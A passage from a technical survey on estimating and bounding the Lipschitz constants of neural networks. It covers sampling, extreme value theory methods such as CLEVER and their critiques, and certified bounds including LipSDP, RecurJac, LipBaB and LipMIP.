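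Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer of four language models, on prompts that include Wikipedia text, Python code, mathematics and news. They study a method of interpreting a model's internal states through its average Jacobian, and show that the singular values of the average can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices. The individual matrices are better for a Lipschitz estimate because the norm of the average, while still a lower bound on L, may be far below the largest individual norm.

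*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports singular values of the Jacobian for nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B, from the input embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input) to the last hidden state before the output layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value is 615.3 and the second largest is 386.9. As a Lipschitz estimate, 615.3 is a maximum over one sampled point (N = 1).

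The same paper shows that finite differences can be very misleading on such a model. Islam and colleagues moved the input embedding along a sensitive direction in tiny steps, in single precision, and divided each change in the output by the step size. On two sets of 100 prompts, the median slope was zero because most steps left the output unchanged, but a few steps made it jump, which raised the average slopes to 3.8 million and 8.8 million.

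These slopes are not lower bounds on L, because the jumps come from rounding. Dividing by the step inflates the slopes further when the step is smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers that the computer can store. Near 0.01, that gap is about 10⁻⁹ in single precision. A step of 10⁻¹² usually leaves the stored number unchanged but sometimes changes it by about 10⁻⁹, and dividing by 10⁻¹² then makes the slope about a thousand times too large. With a much larger step of 0.1, the directions with larger singular values again produced larger changes in the output, as the Jacobian predicts.

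## Extrapolating from samples with extreme value theory

The largest Jacobian norm among any number of sampled inputs is only a lower bound on L. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws, can estimate how much higher the supremum is. The method splits the samples into batches and records the maximum of each. If the Jacobian norm has an upper limit, the maxima become more closely spaced as they approach it, and a curve fitted to the maxima gives an estimate of that limit. The estimate can be above or below L, so it is not a bound in either direction.

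### The three limiting forms

The method relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Let M be the largest of N independent draws from one distribution. As N grows, M moves towards the top of the distribution, so its distribution settles into a stable shape only if we shift and rescale it for each N. The theorem states that if the rescaled distribution converges to anything other than a single point, the limit has one of three forms. The Fréchet form comes from heavy tails and has no upper limit. The Gumbel form comes from thinner tails, such as those of the normal distribution, and has no upper limit either. The reverse Weibull form has a right endpoint a, which it cannot exceed:

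P(M ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

Here b sets the width of the distribution and c sets its shape. If the draws are Jacobian norms at random inputs and the sampling covers the whole domain, the endpoint a equals L, so the fitted value of a estimates L.

If a Jacobian norm has a finite supremum, the limit cannot be Fréchet, but it can be Gumbel or reverse Weibull. It is Gumbel if, for example, the probability of a draw within z of the supremum is e^(−1/z), which shrinks faster than any power of z. It is reverse Weibull only if this probability shrinks roughly like a power of z. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the limit must have a finite endpoint, which is not quite right because the Gumbel distribution has none.

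A smooth peak meets this condition. Suppose the Jacobian norm near its only peak is L − qr², where r is the distance from the peak and q is a constant. The norm is then within z of L inside a ball of radius √(z/q), which has a probability of about Kz^(d/2) in d dimensions, for some constant K. Hence

P(M ≤ L − z) ≈ (1 − Kz^(d/2))^N ≈ exp(−NKz^(d/2)),

which is the reverse Weibull form with a = L and c = d/2.

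Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, prove a more general version for functions whose drop from an isolated peak grows like the p-th power of the distance from it. The shape parameter is then d/p. Their proof allows finitely many such peaks but excludes plateaus and flat directions. The paper is about the stability of dynamical systems and does not estimate L, but the argument applies to any function with such a peak.

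The shape parameter determines how far to extrapolate. For a smooth peak, the distance from the average batch maximum to the endpoint, in standard deviations of the batch maxima, is as follows:

| Dimensions d | Shape c | Distance to the endpoint, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 784 | 392 | 306 |

For example, suppose the batch maxima average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If c is 5, as for a smooth peak in ten dimensions, the endpoint is 10.2. Using 4 or 6 instead gives 9.8 or 10.6, so a moderate error in the shape has little effect. For a smooth peak in 784 dimensions, c is 392 and the endpoint is 161, but if c is 200 the endpoint is 86. After centring and rescaling, the curves for 200 and 392 are almost identical, and both are very close to the Gumbel curve, which has no endpoint. A few hundred maxima are too few to distinguish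 them, so the data barely constrain the endpoint even when the theory applies perfectly. The data constrain the endpoint better if the norm varies in only a few directions, because only those count towards c.

### From Wood and Zhang to CLEVER

Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, used this idea for functions of one variable. Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, adopt their procedure. The procedure draws batches of input pairs, with the inputs in each pair no more than a chosen distance apart. It computes each pair's slope, which is the output difference divided by the input distance, and keeps the largest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the fitted location parameter as the estimate of L. The estimate converges to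 the true constant if the distance limit shrinks to zero while the batch size and the number of batches both go to infinity.

Weng and colleagues adapted the idea to image classifiers in a method called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. They replaced slopes between pairs with gradient norms, and they estimated the local Lipschitz constant in a ball around one image. The goal was to estimate how much an attacker must change an image x₀ to turn the predicted class into a chosen rival class. Let g be the predicted class's score minus the rival's. CLEVER then works as follows:

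1. Draw a batch of points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x₀.
2. Compute the norm of the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for many batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable.
5. Take the fitted endpoint a as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
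6. Report the smaller of g(x₀)/a and R as the robustness score.

The score is the usual robustness radius, capped at R because the estimate covers only the ball. If the attack may target any class, the score is the smallest such radius over all the rival classes. The method also works for other distances. For example, if distance means the largest change in any pixel, step 2 uses the sum of the absolute partial derivatives.

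Weng and colleagues also checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the observed maxima and the fitted curve, and rejects the curve if the gap is larger than chance would explain.

### The 2018 experiments

The original experiments covered four networks trained on MNIST, four on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. For each image and rival class, Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points with R = 5, or 512,000 gradients. Each batch took 5 seconds for ResNet-50 on a graphics card of the time, so all 500 took about 42 minutes. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score. As with the sampled maximum, a stable score doesn't mean the estimate is near L.

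At the 5% significance level, between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, depending on the network, the rival class and the norm, and most of the rates were above 99%. These rates are suspiciously high. Even if the reverse Weibull form were exactly right and its parameters fixed in advance, the test would reject about 5% of the images. Here the parameters were fitted to the same maxima used in the test, which brings the curve closer to the data than the standard test allows for, so the high pass rates are weaker evidence for the reverse Weibull form than they seem.

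Weng and colleagues checked the scores against the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method that looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. They also computed scores with Wood and Zhang's slopes, except for the ImageNet networks. The table gives averages for randomly chosen rival classes, in Euclidean distance.

| Network | Change found by the attack | CLEVER score | Score from slopes |
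|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 37.531 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | – |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | – |

A valid robustness radius cannot exceed the size of a successful attack. The slope-based scores are about five to twenty times that size, so the slopes greatly underestimate L, as slopes between random pairs of points usually do in high dimensions.

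CLEVER does much better, but it also fails on some images. When an attack succeeds within the score's radius, g falls from g(x₀) to zero or below over a distance shorter than the score. Its average slope over that distance is steeper than the fitted endpoint, so the estimate of L must have been too low. This happened on 15% to 25% of the images for Inception-v3, depending on the rival class, and on at most 4% for ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues note that the score exceeded the attack distance by a fairly small amount in these cases. But in five of the 33 combinations of network and rival class, the average score exceeded the average attack distance. The worst was a small CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as the target, where the score averaged 0.599 and the attack distance averaged 0.262.

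Weng and colleagues take a small positive gap between the score and the size of the attack as a sign that the attack is nearly optimal, but it could equally mean that the estimate of L is too low. With the true L, the score would equal the size of the smallest successful attack only if g fell at its steepest rate in the ball all the way from the image to the decision boundary. If the network's steepness varies a lot within the ball, a correct score should be well below the size of the attack.

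The choice of R also matters because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. An ImageNet image here has around 150,000 numbers, so half of the uniform samples are more than 4.9999 from the centre. The attacks change the image by only about 0.6, so CLEVER's samples give very little information about the gradients between the image and its nearest adversarial examples.

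### Goodfellow's staircase

Ian Goodfellow objected that the method can fail completely on a sensitive network. In his example, from Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, a function rounds every input to one of a fixed set of levels before an ordinary network g processes it. With s levels per unit, the rounding function is

h(x) = ⌈sx⌉/s,

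where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The combined function g(h(x)) is flat between the jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. CLEVER would treat it as constant and give it the highest possible score, even though an attacker can fool it about as easily as g. With s = 255 the rounding is as fine as that of an ordinary 8-bit image, so it hardly affects what the network does.

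The staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow linear ramp. If the ramps take up a share t of each step, the slope of h is 1/t on a ramp and zero elsewhere. Narrowing the ramps raises the true Lipschitz constant and makes samples less likely to land on them. With one input and t = 10⁻⁷, h has a slope of ten million on the ramps, but there is a 95% probability that all 512,000 samples miss them, in which case CLEVER estimates L as zero. The three-unit network works in the same way, with a single ramp.

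Goodfellow adds that numerical error can hide gradients even in networks that weren't designed to hide them, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A careful user would notice if every gradient were exactly zero. It would be more worrying if only the steepest gradients were hidden, because the remaining maxima would look normal.

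### The reply

Later in 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding layer and can deal with it. They use a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed for attacking such defences. The network processes the rounded input h(x) as usual, but backpropagation treats the rounding as if it had slope 1, because h(x) is close to x. The gradient norm at each sample is then the norm of g's gradient at h(x), which is generally not zero.

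They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. For random rival classes, the average score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 with each colour channel reduced to 3 bits, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. So with the corrected gradients, neither kind of preprocessing made the network look more robust any longer.

This answers the objection for a known, replaceable layer by estimating the steepness of a different function, g. A radius computed for g need not hold for the network with rounding. Suppose g(x) = 0.15 − x, the prediction flips when g reaches zero, and the preprocessing rounds x down to a multiple of 0.1. At x = 0.1999, the rounded input is 0.1, so the margin is 0.05. The slope of g has size 1, so the score is also 0.05. But moving x to 0.2 changes the rounded input to 0.2 and flips the prediction. The true distance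 is 0.0001, 500 times smaller than the score.

The reply also doesn't help with steep regions that come from the network's ordinary weights. The three-unit network has no rounding layer to replace, and its ramp is part of the function whose Lipschitz constant we want. Weng and colleagues point out that they take gradients of the raw class scores, before the final conversion to probabilities. This avoids numerical saturation in that conversion but not in sigmoid units deeper in the network. They also expect randomly perturbed inputs to escape small areas where the gradient is masked. That helps if the masked area is a small patch around the image, but in Goodfellow's example the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

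The same paper introduces a second-order score for smooth networks, such as those with tanh units. If the gradient of g at x₀ has norm β and its second-derivative matrix has norm at most A throughout the ball, then moving a distance r can lower g by at most βr + Ar²/2. Setting this equal to the margin γ gives the radius

r = (−β + √(β² + 2Aγ)) / A,

again capped at R. The gradient at x₀ is known exactly, but A is a supremum over the ball, and Weng and colleagues estimate it by the same extrapolation from batch maxima. A narrow region of high curvature can therefore escape this method just as a narrow steep region escapes the first. On a seven-layer tanh network, the two scores were similar on average, at 0.057 for the original and 0.051 for the second-order version when the target was the least likely class.

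CLEVER remains the standard example of the approach, and the 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues uses it to present extreme value theory.

### What a good fit cannot show

A goodness-of-fit test on the batch maxima cannot reveal a region that the samples missed. Suppose a smooth network's Jacobian norm peaks gently at 2 over most of the domain but reaches 1,000 in a region with probability 10⁻⁷. There is a 95% chance that all 512,000 samples miss that region. If they do, the batch maxima are the same as if the region did not exist, so the reverse Weibull curve fits well and its endpoint is near 2. Zanotta and colleagues likewise note that passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in their own method does not prove that the samples cover the space adequately.

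This is consistent with the limit theorem, which applies as the batch size goes to infinity. Here the steep region starts to dominate the batch maxima only when batches contain tens of millions of samples. With smaller batches, the maxima can closely follow a reverse Weibull curve with the wrong endpoint.

For ReLU networks there is also a theoretical difficulty. The limit need not exist, because the gradient norm takes a single value in each of the network's finitely many linear regions. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of U units, an appendix to Weng and colleagues' original paper proves that there are at most

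C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

different values, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. Three units and two inputs, for instance, allow at most seven.

As the batches grow, the share of their maxima equal to the largest of these values approaches 100%. Shifting and rescaling can't spread that value out, so the limit is a single point and the theorem does not apply. In the three-unit network with batches of 1,024, about 36% of the batch maxima are 1 and 64% are 50. A reverse Weibull curve can't fit two isolated values, but no fit is needed because the largest maximum is already L.

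A large ReLU network has so many linear regions that the maxima of batches of feasible size look continuous, and a reverse Weibull curve may fit them well. The curve is then an empirical approximation. Its endpoint may be close to L, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

### Probabilistic overestimates in control

In robotics and control, underestimating L can cause an accident, so researchers have added a safety margin to the fitted endpoint. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) presents a method for planning a robot's movements with a neural network that predicts how the robot will respond to commands. The network is accurate near its training data, but the method also requires a limit on how wrong it can be elsewhere. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the prediction error, e is the largest error at any training point, and every point in the domain is within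 distance τ of a training point, then the error is at most e + Lτ throughout the domain. This bound can fail if L is underestimated.

They estimate L from slopes between random pairs, fit the reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, and continue only if the fit passes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The estimate is then

â + Φ⁻¹(ρ) × SE,

where â is the fitted endpoint, SE is its standard error, ρ is the desired probability that the estimate is at least L, and Φ⁻¹ converts ρ into a number of standard errors. For ρ = 0.975, that number is 1.96. The planner needs three such constants, and with independent samples for each, all three are large enough with probability ρ³, or about 93%.

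For a simulated two-dimensional system, the endpoint was 0.117 and the margin 0.0007; for a simulated quadrotor drone, they were 0.205 and 0.011. The fits passed with p-values of 0.56 and 0.43, above the threshold of 0.05. In 70 runs of the two-dimensional system, the largest deviation from the planned path was 0.199, within the predicted limit of 0.215, and the quadrotor hit no obstacles in 500 runs. These results are good evidence that the planner works on these tasks, but they are a weaker test of the Lipschitz estimates, because each run checks the prediction error only along the robot's path.

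The 97.5% probability holds only if the pairs are independent draws that cover the whole domain, the batch maxima have a reverse Weibull limit, and the batches are large enough for the maxima to follow it closely. Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is valid only as the batch size goes to infinity. The margin covers only the random error in fitting the endpoint. For the two-dimensional system, the margin is 0.6% of the estimate, so the estimate would be too low if the samples missed a region with slopes 1% above the fitted endpoint.

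The standard error of a maximum-likelihood endpoint usually relies on a normal approximation, which requires a shape parameter c above 2. For gradient norms near a smooth peak, this means that the norm has to vary in more than four directions. If c is below 1, the likelihood has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the endpoint approaches the largest observation. The standard error may therefore be invalid in low dimension. Extrapolation also has problems in high dimension, because the endpoint is too far from the data.

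Zaker and colleagues use the same margin in a method for certifying the stability of large networks of interacting systems. The margin is 1.28 standard errors for 90% confidence and 4.26 for 99.999%. If the fitted endpoint were 1 with a standard error of 0.01, even the 99.999% margin would raise the estimate only to 1.04, which would be little help if the true constant were 50. If the fit fails the test, their algorithm collects more data or changes the settings and tries again, which gives a wrong model more chances to pass. Their case study of a network of 10,000 oscillators assumes a Lipschitz constant of 0.06, so it does not test the estimator.

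*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses Wood and Zhang's procedure without a margin. It uses the constant to bound where an untried action could take a system, so that a learning algorithm can avoid unsafe states. Even if every assumption of the fit holds and the estimate's error is symmetric, an estimate without a margin is too low about half the time.

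Zanotta and colleagues are the most explicit about what their probability means. They estimate the maximum of a function that must stay negative for a system to be stable, using noisy gradient ascent to concentrate samples on high values. They then refit the curve to many random resamples of the batch maxima and use a high percentile of the resulting endpoints as an upper confidence bound. They report certifying a 500-dimensional system at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. The proof assumes that the ascent has run long enough for its samples to follow a particular long-run distribution. If the samples' joint distribution differs from the assumed one by at most δ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the confidence falls by at most δ. They call the result a "conditional statistical certificate" because δ is unknown without a proof of how quickly the sampler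 converges.

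## Certified upper bounds computed from the weights

An upper bound computed from the weights does not depend on which inputs are sampled, unlike estimates from sampling or extrapolation. The input affects the Jacobian only through the slopes of the activation functions, and those slopes have known limits. Replacing each slope by its limits gives a bound that holds for every input, including those in steep regions too narrow for sampling to find. Such a bound may be far above the Lipschitz constant L, and tightening it takes more computation. Methods that compute L exactly work only on very small networks.

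### The weight-product bound

Take a network with three weight matrices and an activation function after each of the first two. The chain rule gives its Jacobian as

J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁,

where D₁(x) and D₂(x) are diagonal matrices of activation slopes. For ReLU these slopes are 0 or 1. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its own norm, so a product of matrices stretches it by at most the product of their norms. The diagonal matrices have norm at most 1. Hence, for every x,

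‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

The right-hand side is the weight-product bound. It also has a proof that doesn't use derivatives. Two inputs a distance r apart are at most ‖W₁‖r apart after the first matrix, ReLU cannot increase that distance, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The bound therefore holds at kinks and on non-convex domains.

In the three-unit network, W₁ is a column of three ones, with norm √3, and W₂ is the row (1, 49, −49), with norm √4803. The weight-product bound is √3 × √4803, or about 120, while L is 50. For the narrower stretch with slope 50,000, which a thousand samples almost always miss, the bound is about 122,000. Both bounds are about 2.4 times L, but they always account for the steep stretch because they are computed from the large weights that create it.

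Each factor in the product has to be an upper bound too. Power iteration approaches a matrix's norm from below, so stopping it early can make the product too small. If the norms of 50 layers are each 1% too low, the product is 39% too low. Using too small a Lipschitz constant for an activation function can cause the same error. According to Luo and colleagues, the constant for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, is about 1.13. Assuming it is 1 would make the product too small by a factor of 4.3 over twelve layers.

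Scaman and Virmaux extend the bound to any function that a program computes in differentiable steps. When a network adds the outputs of several branches, their bounds add too. A residual module outputs x + φ(x), so its constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. If φ has a constant of 2 in each of sixteen such modules in a row, the bound for the whole sequence is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. Luo and colleagues prove the general rule for networks without loops, which is to multiply the constants along each path from input to output and then add up the products.

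### Why the product is loose

The factor of 2.4 in the three-unit network has two causes. First, the bound counts the third unit, which is off on the steep stretch. Without that unit, the matrices' norms fall to √2 and √2402 and their product to 69.3, so including it inflates the bound by a factor of 1.73. The remaining factor of 1.39 arises because a step in x changes the two active units equally, in the direction (1, 1), while the second matrix stretches the direction (1, 49) most. Where all three units are on, the first matrix's output, (1, 1, 1), is almost perpendicular to (1, 49, −49), and the slope is only 1.

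The product also doesn't depend on the biases, the constants that determine where each unit switches on. If all three units switched on at x = 0, the function would be relu(x), with L = 1, but the bound would still be 120.

These losses multiply with depth. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised network in which every weight matrix has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of successive layers are random. Even with the most favourable choice of active units, only about 1/π of the stretching passes from one wide layer to the next. With five weight matrices, the product of their spectral norms is too high by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

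They also trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which are small enough that Jacobians computed on a fine grid give a close estimate of L.

| Layers | Weight-product bound | SeqLip bound | Largest norm on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth increases from four layers to ten, the weight product grows from 5 times the grid value to over 1,100 times. SeqLip, the paper's improved bound, partly accounts for the directions in which the matrices stretch their inputs. It splits the Jacobian into one factor for each activation layer, dividing the stretching of each middle matrix between the two neighbouring factors. For each factor, it then computes the largest norm over all on/off combinations of that layer's units. For the three-unit network, this is the largest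 value of |s₁ + 49s₂ − 49s₃| with each s equal to 0 or 1, which is 50, the exact constant.

Twenty units have about a million on/off combinations, which can all be checked. A wide layer has far too many, so Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search instead. The search can miss the worst combination, so its result is not a certified upper bound. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, it lowers the estimate from 3.62 × 10⁷ to 5.45 × 10⁶.

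### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the effect of all the units jointly. It is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can handle such problems in polynomial time.

The three-unit network is small enough to show how it works. Let two inputs differ by Δ, and let zᵢ be the resulting change in the output of unit i. ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so zᵢ lies between 0 and Δ, and therefore zᵢ(Δ − zᵢ) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by z₁ + 49z₂ − 49z₃. LipSDP chooses non-negative multipliers τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and the smallest ζ for which

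(z₁ + 49z₂ − 49z₃)² + 2 Σ τᵢ zᵢ(Δ − zᵢ) ≤ ζΔ²

holds for all real numbers Δ, z₁, z₂ and z₃. For changes that the network can produce, the sum is non-negative, so dropping it shows that the squared output change is at most ζΔ². Hence L ≤ √ζ. The multipliers 50, 2450 and 2450 give ζ = 2500, so the bound is exactly 50. Checking the inequality for all real numbers amounts to checking the eigenvalues of a 4 × 4 matrix.

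LipSDP is not exact in general. Like the weight product, it does not depend on the biases, so it allows combinations of active units that no input produces. It also gives one bound for all inputs. With a = 0.4, the three-unit network has a local constant of 1 between 0.6 and 0.8, but LipSDP returns 50. It applies only to Euclidean distance.

Memory is the main obstacle to using LipSDP on larger networks, because its matrix has a row for every input and hidden unit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, rewrite the problem so that gradient descent can solve it. Their method, LipDiff, replaces the matrix condition with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue, weighted heavily enough to leave the optimal value unchanged. It starts from values that reproduce the weight-product bound, so stopping early still gives a bound at least that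 good. The table gives their bounds for a single class score.

| Network | Matrix side | Weight product | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 128 hidden units | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 3 min |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 46 min |

The standard solver ran out of memory on the second network even though the server had 528 GB. LipDiff's bounds there are valid but not fully optimised, since a slower variant with exact eigenvalues reached 13.08 on the MNIST convolutional network. The result depends heavily on the starting point, and the same method ended at 2,202 when it started from random values.

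For AlexNet, Wang and colleagues had to split the network into parts, bound each part and multiply the results. This gave a bound 73% lower than the weight-product bound. Like the weight-product bound, it can still be too high, because the direction that one part stretches most may not be the direction that the next part stretches most.

### Propagating intervals through a region

Biases matter when bounding the local constant because they determine which units can switch within the region. Interval methods first use the range of the network's inputs to compute a range for each unit's input. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive, slope 0 if it is entirely negative, and otherwise could have any slope from 0 to 1. Applying the chain rule to these slope ranges gives lower and upper limits for every entry of the Jacobian.

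Between 0.6 and 0.8, all three units of the three-unit network are on, so the interval method gives a slope of exactly 1. Over the whole domain the second and third units are undecided, and the slope is in

1 + [0, 49] + [−49, 0] = [−48, 50].

The bound is 50, which is exact, although the network never has a negative slope.

In deeper networks the ranges widen at every layer, because simple interval arithmetic treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently. Linear bound propagation reduces this widening by bounding each unit with linear functions of earlier quantities instead of fixed numbers. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) uses linear bound propagation to compute the units' ranges and then tightens the Jacobian's limits as well. Where a partial product of the Jacobian has an entry of known sign, the worst slope for the adjoining unit must be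 at one end of the slope's range. RecurJac fixes the slope at that end, merges the two neighbouring weight matrices and repeats the calculation on the resulting shallower network.

RecurJac works for many activation functions and any p-norm, including the Euclidean norm (p = 2), the sum of absolute values (p = 1) and the largest absolute value (p = ∞). On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with about 7,800 hidden units, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one local bound on a single processor core. Fast-Lip, an earlier interval method without the recursion, took 2.4 seconds. For small regions, RecurJac's bounds were sometimes a hundred times lower than Fast-Lip's. As the region grew, RecurJac's bounds levelled off at a global bound orders of magnitude below the weight product.

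Bounding the Jacobian's entries separately can give a loose bound for Euclidean distance. The final bound is the norm of a matrix that holds each entry's largest possible size, though the entries may never reach those sizes at the same input. For example, if a function returns the largest of 784 numbers, each partial derivative can be 1, but only one of them at a time. L is therefore 1, but even perfect entrywise limits would give a bound of √784 = 28.

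A robustness guarantee can be tighter if it uses the local bounds for balls of every radius up to the largest, instead of only the largest ball's bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that a move of length R changes the output by at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to R, where L(t) is the local bound for the ball of radius t. For the two-class classifier built from the three-unit network, at x = 0.411 with a margin of 0.035, the global constant gave a radius of 0.0007. But L(t) is 1 up to t = 0.01, where the ball reaches the steep stretch, and 50 just beyond it. The integral therefore reaches 0.01 at t = 0.01 and grows by the remaining 0.025 over the next 0.0005. The guaranteed radius is 0.0105, which is the actual distance to the point where the predicted class changes.

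### PROLIP: a certified region and its probability

A local bound says nothing about how often inputs fall in its region. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, add that information with an algorithm called PROLIP. They assume that a generative model describes the inputs: it draws a list of normally distributed numbers, the latent vector, and a second network converts that vector into an image. PROLIP then works as follows:

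1. Choose a box of latent vectors.
2. Use interval arithmetic to find a box of images that contains everything the generator can produce from them.
3. Bound the classifier's Lipschitz constant over the box of images with a method based on Fast-Lip.
4. Compute the probability that two random latent vectors both fall in the box, which is easy because the coordinates are independent.

This gives a proved bound for every pair of images from the box and the exact probability of drawing such a pair. Random sampling covers nearly all of the distribution with high confidence, but it doesn't limit the Jacobian norms at the remaining inputs.

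Even the largest boxes in the experiments contain a random latent vector with probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Each latent vector has 100 coordinates, and these boxes extend 0.1 either side of a random centre in each. A coordinate falls in such a range with probability at most 0.08. Yet the boxes are still too large for the interval arithmetic. The bound for the MNIST classifier is 115.4 whether the boxes extend 0.1 or 0.001, because even at 0.001 the computed box of images covers everything the generator could output. A single box containing every latent vector would give the same bound, which would then hold with probability 1.

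Boxes that extend only 0.00001 lower the bound to between 10.7 and 17.5, but covering even 1% of the distribution would take more than 10⁵⁰⁷ of them. Mangal and colleagues sketch a search that would add up the probability of many boxes, but they leave open how to choose the boxes. The bounds can also be very loose. For the larger of their two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the bounds are between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 8 × 10¹⁴.

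### Exact computation

An undecided unit makes an interval bound loose because the calculation allows for both of its states at once. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) removes this uncertainty by branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit, splits the region into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off, and computes a new interval bound for each. It then repeats this for whichever part has the highest bound, and stops when that part has no undecided units.

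In the three-unit network, LipBaB starts with a bound of 50 and divides the domain at a, where the second unit switches on. Left of a, both undecided units are off and the slope is 1. Right of a, the third unit is still undecided and the slope is between 1 and 50. LipBaB divides this part again at a + 0.001, which gives one part with slope 50 and another with slope 1. The highest bound now belongs to a part with no undecided units, so L is exactly 50.

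At every stage of LipBaB, the highest remaining bound is a valid upper bound on L, and the largest norm in any fully decided part is a lower bound. A user can therefore stop once the two are within a chosen factor of each other. For a network with ten inputs and 90 hidden units, on a box of side 0.1, the Euclidean bound started at 139.8 after 0.2 seconds, fell to 30.7 after 19 seconds, and reached the exact value, 19.5, after 79 seconds. The linear-programming solver that checks whether a part is empty has a small tolerance, so LipBaB may occasionally keep an empty part, which could make the answer slightly too high but not too low.

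LipMIP, from Jordan and Dimakis, finds the exact Lipschitz constant by mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable equal to 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Linear constraints describe how the network computes its output and backpropagates its gradient, and a standard solver maximises the gradient's norm. LipMIP handles the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, which linear constraints can express, but not the Euclidean norm, which is quadratic. It needs a bounded domain and a network in general position, the condition that rules out wrong derivatives at kinks. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

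Exact Lipschitz constants make it possible to measure how loose the faster bounds are. Jordan and Dimakis tested networks with 60 hidden units, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, over a small box of images. They also tested networks with 70 hidden units, trained on synthetic data, over the whole unit cube.

| Method | Excess over the exact constant, digits | Excess over the exact constant, synthetic data |
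|---|---|---|
| LipMIP with the 0-or-1 condition relaxed | 39% | 362% |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP | 114% | 39% |
| Weight product | 213% | 997% |

Fast-Lip and the relaxed version of LipMIP do best on the small box, where the biases determine the state of many units. LipSDP cannot use the restriction to the box, but it does much better over the whole cube. The comparison uses a non-Euclidean norm, which puts the Euclidean methods at a disadvantage. The weight product's error includes a conversion factor of √d for d inputs, and conversion may also account for part of LipSDP's error.

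The next table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | Norm | Domain | Result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | Euclidean | All inputs | Upper bound | 55 s for 128 hidden units |
| LipDiff | Euclidean | All inputs | Upper bound | 46 min for a CIFAR-10 convolutional network |
| RecurJac | Any p-norm | A ball | Upper bound | 10.5 s for about 7,800 hidden units |
| LipMIP | 1 or infinity | A bounded region | Exact | 69 s on average for 60 hidden units |
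| LipBaB | Any p-norm | A box or all inputs | Exact | 79 s for 90 hidden units |

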